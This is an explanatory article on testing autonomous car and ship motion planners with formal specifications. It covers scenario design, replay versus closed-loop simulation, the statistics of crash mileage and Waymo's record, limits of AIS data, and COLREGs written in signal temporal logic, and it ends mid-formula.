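# Specification-guided testing of autonomous vehicles and ships when real-world data are scarce

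## What is tested, and how a simulated test works

Specification-guided testing is a way to check the software that steers self-driving cars and autonomous ships. Engineers write traffic rules and safety requirements in a form that a computer can check, use them to construct or search for dangerous situations in simulation, and then judge the outcome against the same requirements. It is a form of scenario-based testing, in which developers put a system through chosen traffic situations instead of counting the kilometres it covers without an accident. It is most useful for situations so rare in real traffic that recordings contain few examples.

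International rules for validating autonomous vehicles and ships are recent. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, including a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, adopted a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The Code, included in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), calls for detailed simulation alongside tests of components and complete systems.

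### The motion planner

The software of an automated vehicle usually runs in three stages. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The motion planner uses that list, a map or chart, the route and the vehicle's own state to compute a path and speed for the next few seconds, or the next few minutes on a ship. A controller then converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, or rudder and engine commands.

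Some designs add a prediction step before the planner. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), a model trained on data predicts where other road users will go, and an optimisation routine plans around the prediction. Other designs merge the planner and controller. *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) describes a vessel by its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. At each time step, the planner receives an observation and returns a forward acceleration and a turning acceleration, without first planning a separate path.

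A rule-based planner follows driving rules that engineers wrote. A standard example for cars is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds. A learned planner is typically a neural network, and training sets the numbers inside it. Imitation learning adjusts those numbers until the planner's output resembles recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, the planner acts in a simulator, and training favours actions that earned a high score. A learned planner has no line of code that fixes the following distance, as a rule-based planner does, so a tester has to run it to find out what it does.

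### Recorded data, open loop and closed loop

Most recordings of road traffic come from cars with sensors, which log camera images and laser scans. Software extracts the tracks of the car and everything that moved around it from these logs. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners, consists of such logs and a simulator.

For ships, the main data source is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course, speed and navigational status to other ships and to shore stations. International law requires it on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Amendments that the IMO adopted in May 2026 will let ships carry VDES, a newer radio system, instead of AIS from January 2028 unless enough governments object.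 An AIS archive contains the tracks that ships reported, but no pictures or radar echoes.

There are two ways to test a planner on a recording. In open-loop replay, the tester gives the planner a recorded moment and measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the human driver took. The planner's next input comes from the recording, whatever path it proposed. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the vehicle as the planner directs, and the planner's next input reflects the result. Suppose the recorded driver brakes behind a slowing van and the planner would have braked half a second later. Open-loop replay registers an error of a few metres and puts the car back where the human had it. In closed-loop simulation, the car ends up closer to the van, and the planner has to continue from that position.

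nuPlan offers open-loop replay and two forms of closed-loop simulation. In the non-reactive form, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the vehicle under test does. In the reactive form they respond to it. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) gives scores from 0 to 100 for several planners in all three settings, among them these:

| Planner | How it works | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
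|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | scores candidate paths and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The ranking reverses because the open-loop score rewards resemblance to a human driver, whereas the closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and the avoidance of collisions. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) had already found the old IDM formula ahead of every leading learned planner in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, points out that the reactive traffic also follows a version of IDM, so an IDM planner is tested among vehicles that drive much as it does. This may explain part of its lead.

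Closed-loop simulation has since become the standard way to evaluate planners. Planners trained only to imitate human driving still lag behind rule-based ones. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that they adhere poorly to safety constraints, and its own rule-based planner outperforms PDM-Closed. How a test is scored is a separate choice from whether it runs in closed loop. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) warns that some closed-loop scores still include a term for matching the recorded human's driving, which reintroduces the bias towards imitation.

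### Scenarios and the operational design domain

A scenario is a short traffic situation, defined by a starting state and the behaviour of the other road users or vessels. The usual terms for its levels of detail come from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, which experts can discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, so a computer can run it.

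*SceML* (2021) illustrates the three levels with a junction. In the functional scenario, a car turns right while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical scenario allows a lane width of 2.5 to 3.5 m, a car speed of 1.0 to 2.0 m/s and a bicycle speed of 0.8 to 1.2 m/s. One concrete scenario has a lane width of 3.0 m, a car speed of 1.3 m/s and a bicycle speed of 1.0 m/s. Varying each value in steps of 0.1 gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, and steps of 0.01 give more than 400,000.

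A logical scenario can also specify relations between its quantities. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck on a curved motorway. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's, so any combination of values that puts the car in front is invalid.

A test described in ordinary language can be more ambiguous than it seems. Austel, Steidel and Westphal's *Formal Specification of Traffic Scenarios in Scenario-based Testing of Maritime Assistance Systems* starts from a request to test a ship's object detector with a stationary object "a few meters straight ahead or slightly towards the port [left] side" while the ship moved slowly. The request didn't specify whether to measure from the bow or the middle of the ship. After interviews with the test engineer, it became a distance of 10 to 15 m between the centres of the ship and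 the object, a bearing between dead ahead and 10 degrees to port, and a speed of 1.5 to 2 knots.

The term "concrete scenario" can mean either the conditions at the start of a run or the complete history of a finished run. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) try to remove this ambiguity in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. They treat a finished run as a function that assigns a scene, a snapshot of everything relevant, to each instant. In their example, an object starts at the point (−50, 100) with velocity (10, −5), so at time t it is at (−50 + 10t, 100 − 5t). This history assumes that the velocity stays constant, and a different model of motion would produce a different run from the same start. A tester can therefore fix the start and the other traffic in advance, but the run exists only once the planner under test has acted. They also define an abstract scenario, which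 sits between the functional and logical levels and states conditions that a run must meet without listing parameters to vary.

The choice of test scenarios depends on the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples for cars. One system drives only in slow motorway traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings, and the other drives only in a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. ISO 34503, the international standard for road vehicles, sorts such conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The domain limits the ranges in a system's logical scenarios, so a planner for the 25 mph vehicle needs no test at motorway speed.

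The MASS Code for ships uses the term more broadly. Its design domain applies to a single onboard system and covers component failures as well as external limits such as maximum wind speed and wave height. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and cannot do. Under the text IMO adopted, a system should be able to detect whether it is still inside its design domain, and a ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state.

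### Encounters at sea and the closest point of approach

Cars follow lanes, signs and signals, which are usually absent on open water. There, the duties of two ships depend on how they meet. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) set out these duties and have been in effect since 15 July 1977, according to NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*. They distinguish three types of encounter between two power-driven vessels in sight of each other.

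- **Head-on.** The vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both give way: each turns to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. A vessel in doubt must assume that the situation is head-on, in the wording that Portreath Harbour reproduces.
- **Crossing.** The vessel that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, does not cross ahead of the other.
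- **Overtaking.** The overtaking vessel keeps clear. A vessel counts as overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side, as the manual page *Head-on Situation* explains.

The vessel that must keep clear is the give-way vessel. Rule 16, as printed in Maritime SA's *RULE 11*, requires it to take "early and substantial action". In a crossing or overtaking situation, the other vessel is the stand-on vessel, which keeps its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. But Rule 17, as summarised in IMO's *COLREG*, permits the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre on its own once the give-way vessel is evidently failing to act.

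All of this applies only if the vessels risk colliding, which navigators judge using two numbers. The distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is the smallest separation the vessels will reach if both keep course and speed. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to get there.

Take one crossing. Own ship, the vessel under test, heads north at 5 m/s. Another ship, 1,000 m to the east and 1,000 m to the north, heads west at 5 m/s. Write each quantity as an (east, north) pair. The other ship's position relative to own ship is r = (1000, 1000). Its relative velocity, its own velocity minus that of own ship, is w = (−5, 0) − (0, 5) = (−5, −5). After t seconds the relative position is r + tw = (1000 − 5t, 1000 − 5t). The length of that pair is smallest at

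TCPA = −(r · w) / (w · w) = −(−5000 − 5000) / (25 + 25) = 200 s,

where the dot means multiplying east by east and north by north and adding the results. At 200 s the relative position is (0, 0), so DCPA is 0. Both ships will arrive at the point 1,000 m north of where own ship started, at the same moment.

The other ship is 45 degrees off own ship's starboard bow, so own ship must give way. If own ship immediately turned 45 degrees to starboard and kept its speed, the relative velocity would become about (−8.54, −3.54). TCPA would fall to 141 s, DCPA would rise to 541 m, and own ship would pass behind the other.

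### One test from specification to verdict

The same crossing can serve as a complete test, starting with the specification. Under the rule that Müller and colleagues use, whenever a crossing in which own ship must give way has persisted for a set time, own ship must make the required change of course within a time limit and be off the collision course within twice that limit. They write this rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. The rule is the standard for judging own ship's behaviour, and its first half also describes the situation the test has to produce.

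The scenario specifies that situation: both ships' starting positions, courses and speeds, and the instruction that the other ship holds its course. The simulator then computes how the ships move. In the model of Müller and colleagues, a ship's speed and heading determine how its position changes, its rate of turn determines how its heading changes, and the accelerations the planner commands determine how its speed and rate of turn change, all within fixed limits. At every time step, the simulator passes the current situation to the planner, the planner returns a command, and the simulator computes where both ships are a moment later. If the planner holds its ship's course, the ships meet after 200 s. If it turns early, they pass several hundred metres apart, though somewhat closer than the calculated 541 m, because a simulated ship needs time to turn.

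The simulation produces a table of positions, headings and speeds at each time step. An automatic check evaluates the formula on that table and reports whether the run satisfied it, often with a robustness value, which measures the margin by which the run satisfied or violated it.

A test result counts only after a check that the intended situation occurred. Austel and colleagues therefore divide a test case into two specifications, one for conducting the test and one for evaluating it. For a trial in which a ship passes two nearly stationary vessels, their conduct specification requires the ship to start 100 to 110 m from the nearer vessel, with the two vessels 20 to 30 m apart and each moving at less than 0.2 knots. If wind or current disrupts these conditions, the crew repeats the run. Starting positions are easy to set in a simulator, but a planner that changes course in the first seconds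 can prevent the intended crossing, and the run then can't test the give-way rule. A run that meets the conduct specification receives a pass or a fail. The tester can then move on to the next scenario in a prepared list, or use the result in falsification, where a search program looks for a scenario in which the planner fails.

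## Why recorded driving and sailing are not enough

Instead of preparing scenarios, a developer could drive the vehicle in ordinary traffic and count its crashes, or replay recordings of those drives against each new version of the motion planner. Both methods use real traffic, so the developer has less need to show that a simulator is realistic. But dangerous situations are so rare that both methods yield too few of them. Recordings also don't show how other traffic would have responded to a planner that behaves differently from the recorded driver.

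### How many miles would demonstrate safety

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive before their crash record proved anything. The simplest case is a car that never has a fatal crash. Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it completes n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate lies below r must drive until a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

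e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r.

The death rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, would still require about 64 million miles without a death.

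This only shows that the car is no worse than a human driver. To show that it is better, the tester has to tell two small rates apart. Call the human rate H and the car's rate λ. Over n miles the car can expect λn deaths, but chance alone makes that count vary by roughly √(λn). The expected gap between the human count and the car's count is (H − λ)n. For 95% confidence the gap must be at least 1.645 times the chance variation, which gives

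n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))².

For a car 20% safer than human drivers, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and the required distance n is almost 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. The test would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, because the car's actual death count is as likely to fall above its expected value as below it. To raise that chance to 80%, we replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

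The required distance depends far more on the size of the improvement than on the confidence level. If the car's fatality rate is lower by a fraction A, the distance is proportional to (1 − A)/A². Detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, while a 50% improvement takes about 1.1 billion. The formula is only approximate at 50% because only six or seven deaths would be expected over that distance.

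Less serious events need much less driving, as Kalra and Paddock's figures for three benchmarks show:

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
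| a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These are minimum figures. They are based on a known, constant human rate, but the US death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They also depend on the car staying the same throughout the test, but a developer that finds a fault after 50 million miles will want to fix it.

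### What fleets have driven since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By then it was adding more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about sixteen months but would still need more than fifty years to cover 11 billion.

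Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents roughly 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense city districts have more crashes than quiet ones. They also raise the injury-crash figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, but they don't adjust the figures for serious injuries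 or airbag deployments.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reached a similar result on injuries with its own method. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial contacts, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute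 could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies have to report their crashes but not their miles.

The mileage argument no longer applies to injuries, because Waymo has driven more than the 161 million miles in the table and its improvement is far larger than 20%. But Waymo gives no separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Some crashes involving its cars have been fatal. According to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph struck a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports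 a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles would be a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million miles, below the human average, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.3, more than twice that average. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts people killed on all types of road, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes on the roads Waymo uses. Nothing in the circumstances of either crash suggests that the Waymo caused it, but a tester who discounted crashes for that reason would have to do the same for the human benchmark, which police data seldom make possible.

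### What a crash record leaves open

A record of this kind accumulates only once the cars are on the road in large numbers, so it can't be the reason for putting them there. Waymo decides whether a release is ready through a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

The record also pools many versions of the software. Waymo argues that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data by release would leave each part too small for firm conclusions. Both points are fair, but if a new planner is much better than the last one in most situations and worse in one rare situation, the combined rate will barely move. By the time the new planner has driven enough miles to be assessed separately, the developer has probably replaced it.

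The comparison also covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which has much snow. It excludes freeways, where Waymo still has limited mileage. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company's cars off freeways in November 2026 after encounters with construction zones. A low crash rate in Phoenix is good evidence about safety there, but its value to a regulator in Oslo depends on how similar the two places are, which the crash rate doesn't measure.

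Engineers often learn little about the planner from an individual crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12 someone ran into a moving one. Of the remaining six, two involved no contact with the Waymo and four had mixed or unclear responsibility. An engineer looking for weaknesses in the planner's decisions would find a handful of useful cases in probably more than 100 million miles of driving.

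Waymo's comparison excludes the clearest planning failure in that review. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it, but after two minutes and 18 seconds an SUV swerved to avoid it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police databases do not list vehicles that nobody hit. That rule is sensible for matching two sets of statistics, but it means that a planner can create danger by stopping in the wrong place without affecting its published crash rate.

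### Prior evidence and smaller events

Critics of the mileage argument object that it assumes no prior knowledge of a car's safety. Before a car drives its first public mile, its developer has reviewed the design, tested the parts and run the software in simulation, all of which is evidence about how often it will crash. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao et al., 2019) raises this objection and proposes a Bayesian method, which combines a prior belief with the observed miles.

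A prior belief based on earlier evidence can reduce the number of test miles needed. Suppose that evidence justifies an exponential distribution for the car's death rate, with a mean of half the human rate. There is then already an 86% probability that the car is safer than a human driver. This prior is equivalent to about 183 million miles driven without a death, so the car needs only another 91 million such miles, instead of 275 million, to bring the probability to 95%.

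So the developer needs fewer test miles, but two thirds of the evidence now comes from the prior. If the developer bases that prior on a simulator that misses an important kind of hazard, the 91 million miles on the road will probably not expose the error, since the hazard may be too rare to appear in them. Zhao and colleagues try to limit this risk by relying only on weak statements of prior belief and assuming the worst case consistent with them. This guards against optimism in the calculation, but someone must still justify the statements with evidence from outside the road test.

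The other objection is that testers should count injuries, minor crashes and hard braking instead of deaths, because these happen far more often and a car that has few of them should also have few deaths. Injuries do happen often enough, since by Kalra and Paddock's figures 3.9 million miles without one is enough to test the injury rate. Inferring few deaths from few minor events, however, assumes a stable ratio between minor and serious events, and Waymo's data give reason to doubt it. Among human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would include ten serious ones, but it had about three. Waymo corrects the human figure for all injury crashes to include unreported ones, but doesn't correct the figure for serious injuries. This correction can't explain the gap, because without it the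 human ratio would be about one in 12, which predicts 15 serious crashes.

The mix of crashes has changed too. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with 15 where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and now make up about half of its injury crashes, against about a sixth in the human benchmark. Safety researchers worked out their ratio from crashes by human drivers, including drunk, speeding and distracted ones, and there is no particular reason for it to hold for a fleet that crashes in different ways. Here the change favoured the automated car. If a planner handled everyday traffic smoothly but failed completely in a rare situation, the ratio would err in the opposite direction, because the low rate of minor crashes would hide the failure.

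Both objections weaken the conclusion that a developer must drive hundreds of millions of miles before it knows anything, but developers still need evidence about the rare situations themselves. Waymo has gathered some by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the one who had to respond.

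### Rarity in recorded data

Even for testers who are not trying to prove a crash rate, recordings supply few difficult test cases. Liu and Feng explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). The "curse of rarity" is a combination of two problems. Safety-critical events are very rare, and the situations in which they occur differ in many variables, such as positions, speeds, road layout, weather and the behaviour of everyone present. Most recorded moments therefore hold almost no information about dangerous events, and the few informative ones are scattered over a vast range of possibilities. This also harms training, because a learned planner adjusts mainly to the uneventful driving that fills its data.

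The planner benchmark nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of driving, or about 32,000 miles if we assume an average speed of 25 mph in city traffic. At the rates for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's table, we would expect 0.06 reported crashes and 0.02 reported injuries over that distance. It would take about sixteen such datasets to expect a single reported crash, and that crash might well be minor.

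The data shortage gets worse as a system gets safer, because failures become rarer. If a system fails r times per mile on average, the relative uncertainty of its estimated failure rate after n miles is about 1/√(rn), so a tester needs about 100 failures to know the rate to within 10%. If the developer makes the planner ten times safer, collecting those 100 failures takes ten times as many miles. Testers can instead sample dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice and correct the estimate afterwards, but the correction requires a model of how often those situations occur.

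### What replay can and cannot test

Even a recording of a dangerous situation is of limited use once the planner acts differently from the recorded driver. Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m apart, and the driver in front keeps going. In the simulation, the planner under test controls the front car, detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes gently, at 3 m/s². If the car behind repeats its recorded movement, it closes the 20 m gap in less than four seconds and hits the front car. A human driver would have slowed down, so the simulator records a collision that was not the planner's fault.

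Replay can also err in the planner's favour. A recorded driver may have slowed to let another car merge, leaving a gap behind that car. If the planner pushes into the gap too aggressively, the test may not reveal the fault, because the replayed car had already slowed down for someone else. In both cases, the other drivers were partly responding to the recorded driver, and their responses stop being valid when the planner departs from the recording. The first second or so after a departure may still be a fair test. The error then grows, fastest in the close interactions that safety testers most want to study.

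Recordings are even harder to use for testing planners that work directly from camera images, because a recording contains only what the camera saw along the original path. Once the vehicle moves a few metres sideways, the simulator has to generate the images itself.

Recordings can also make weak planners look strong. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten et al., 2024) tests this with interPlan, a benchmark built by altering nuPlan recordings, most of which show ordinary driving. In some of the altered versions, a construction site, a crashed car or a parked vehicle blocks the lane. In others, a pedestrian steps into the road, or the vehicle has to change lanes in denser traffic to reach a new destination. These edits make the scenarios difficult, but the road layout and surrounding scene still come from real data.

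Neither rule-based nor learned planners could drive these scenarios safely. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scored over 90 out of 100 in nuPlan's closed-loop tests, considers only paths close to the centre line of its lane, so it cannot find a way round an obstacle that blocks the lane. nuPlan rarely requires such a manoeuvre, so this weakness hardly affected the planner's score. Learned planners struggled because their training data contained few examples of the altered situations. The best result came from a hybrid in which a large language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carried it out.

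The language models of 2024 are long out of date, and so is the ranking, but the lesson about benchmarks has held up better. In 2025, *nuPlan-R* kept nuPlan's scenarios but replaced the simple car-following formula that controls the other traffic with a learned model of how drivers react. Learned planners compared more favourably with rule-based ones in this traffic, particularly in complex interactions. This is compatible with *RAD-LAD*'s less favourable results for planners trained purely by imitation, because each benchmark measures different abilities. A tester therefore cannot infer much about a planner's safety from its score without also knowing which situations the benchmark contained and how the other road users behaved in them.

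### The limits of ship position reports

These problems are worse at sea. No fleet of autonomous ships has a record comparable to Waymo's, and a single encounter can last half an hour. Ships also spend most of their time far from each other, so most of an AIS archive shows vessels holding a steady course with nothing nearby.

Collision-risk models estimate how rarely an encounter between ships ends in a collision. They estimate how many pairs of ships would collide if neither took action, then multiply by the probability that the crews fail to act in time. IWRAP, a program from IALA, the international organisation for aids to navigation, sets this probability by default to about 0.5 in 10,000 for head-on encounters and 1.3 in 10,000 for crossings. An archive of 10,000 crossings on a collision course would therefore contain one or two collisions. Kalra and Paddock's formula applies to encounters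 as well as miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous ship fails in fewer than 1.3 of every 10,000 such crossings, its operator would need about 23,000 of them without a collision, which would take one ship 63 years at one crossing a day.

Near misses are more common than collisions, but an analyst has to decide what counts as one. Two ferries passing 300 m apart in a harbour may be routine, while two tankers passing at that distance on the open sea were probably in danger. A count based on distance alone treats both cases the same, and changing the threshold can change the total considerably. Adding the time to the closest point of approach, the ships' sizes and the type of waterway helps distinguish them, but each addition means another threshold to choose.

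The tracks are also incomplete. Many fishing boats, sailing yachts and motorboats are exempt from the international AIS requirement and transmit only if national law requires it or the owner chooses to. An encounter in the archive may therefore have involved a third vessel that was not recorded. If a ship turned sharply to port to avoid an unrecorded yacht, the turn looks unexplained and illegal in the archive.

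Even for ships that do transmit, the archive may lack the necessary detail. A large ship under way normally sends its position every 2 to 10 seconds, but public archives often keep only one report a minute. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 370 m in a minute. Reports that far apart are good enough for mapping shipping lanes, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether one ship turned before or after the other began to act.

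The greater difficulty is that the collision regulations depend on facts that AIS does not record. Suppose a ship on a crossing course turns 20 degrees to starboard three miles from the other ship. It may be giving way, or it may have reached a turning point on its planned route. AIS messages can include a destination the crew typed in, but not the planned route or the reason for a turn. The crews may also have agreed by radio how to pass each other. The duties of give-way and stand-on vessels apply only when the ships are in sight of one another. In fog, a different rule applies, and neither ship has the right to stand on. An analyst who wants to label a recorded encounter as lawful or unlawful therefore has to look up the weather and guess what the crew could see.

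Replaying AIS tracks works better in some encounters than in others. In a crossing where the ship under test must give way, the other ship is supposed to keep its course and speed, so a recorded track represents it reasonably well as long as the planner acts properly and in good time. In a head-on encounter, both ships should turn to starboard, but the recorded ship turns at the moment that suited the original encounter, whether or not the planner has begun to act. When the ship under test is the stand-on vessel, the recorded ship gives way in almost every case, because crews nearly always do. Replay therefore rarely tests whether the planner can decide, under Rule 17, that the other ship is not giving way.

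## Turning traffic rules into formulas a computer can check

A simulator produces thousands of encounters, too many for a navigator to watch, so a program has to judge whether each ship behaved properly. Programs can't apply phrases such as "early and substantial action", so engineers rewrite each rule as a formula about positions, headings, speeds and times. The formulas need numbers that the law doesn't give, and the numbers engineers choose affect which planners pass.

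### Signal temporal logic

In their survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) describe signal temporal logic (STL) as the preferred language for road rules. The basic parts of STL are predicates, statements about measured quantities that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the speed is below 13 m/s". The words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" combine predicates into longer statements.

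Three operators add time. "Always", written G for "globally", requires a statement to hold at every moment. "Eventually", written F for "future", requires it to hold at one moment or more. "Until", written U, requires one statement to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. Each operator can have a time window, so F[0,5] stopped means that the car comes to a stop at some moment in the next five seconds. Operators can also go inside one another, as in an example from the survey:

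G(pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on pavement)).

The arrow means "if … then". At all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the pavement.

Besides a verdict of true or false, STL gives each run a robustness value, which a program calculates from the inside out:

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| distance > 200 m | distance minus 200 |
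| not A | the value of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A in the time window |
| eventually A | the largest value of A in the time window |
| A until B | for each moment, the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value before then; the result is the largest of these |

Suppose the requirement is "always more than 200 m apart" and two simulated ships are 900, 540, 320, 410 and 760 m apart at successive checks. Subtracting 200 gives margins of 700, 340, 120, 210 and 560 m. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin, +120. If the closest distance had been 150 m, the robustness would have been −50, a violation. For "eventually more than 200 m apart", the robustness is the largest margin, which is +700 for the original distances.

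A tester can use this number to see which of two successful runs came closer to failure. But it depends on a single moment, so a ship that stays 150 m from another for ten minutes gets the same −50 as one that comes that close for a second.

In a simulator the tester knows exactly where both ships are, but at sea, waves and sensor errors make their positions uncertain. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) therefore compute the set of states the other vessel could be in, then find the lowest and highest robustness over that set. An interval from +40 to +160 would be a pass, with a stated statistical confidence, while one from −30 to +90 would leave the verdict open.

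### The crossing rule as a formula

*Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* contains what Krasowski and Althoff believe was the first version of the COLREGs in temporal logic. It covers power-driven vessels on the open sea in good visibility. It uses metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL and has the same three operators. Müller and colleagues later added robustness values.

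In their rule for crossings, own ship is in a crossing that obliges it to give way when three conditions hold at once:

1. **Position.** The other ship lies between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right of own ship's bow.
2. **Orientation.** The other ship's heading points between 5 and 175 degrees to the left of own ship's heading.
3. **Collision course.** The ships will collide if both keep course and speed, and the distance between them divided by their relative speed is less than 420 seconds.

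To test for a collision course, the program draws a circle around each ship. It then shrinks own ship to a point and enlarges the other ship's circle by the radius of own ship's circle. The two lines from the point that just touch the enlarged circle form a cone. If own ship's velocity relative to the other ship points into the cone, the ships are on a collision course. This method uses the ships' sizes, so nobody has to choose a minimum DCPA.

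A brief alignment of two ships shouldn't trigger a duty, so the crossing must also persist. It has to be absent at one time step and then present at every ten-second step up to 60 seconds later. The full rule is

G((¬crossing ∧ G[10,60] crossing) → (F[0,120] turned ∧ F[60,180] ¬crossing)),

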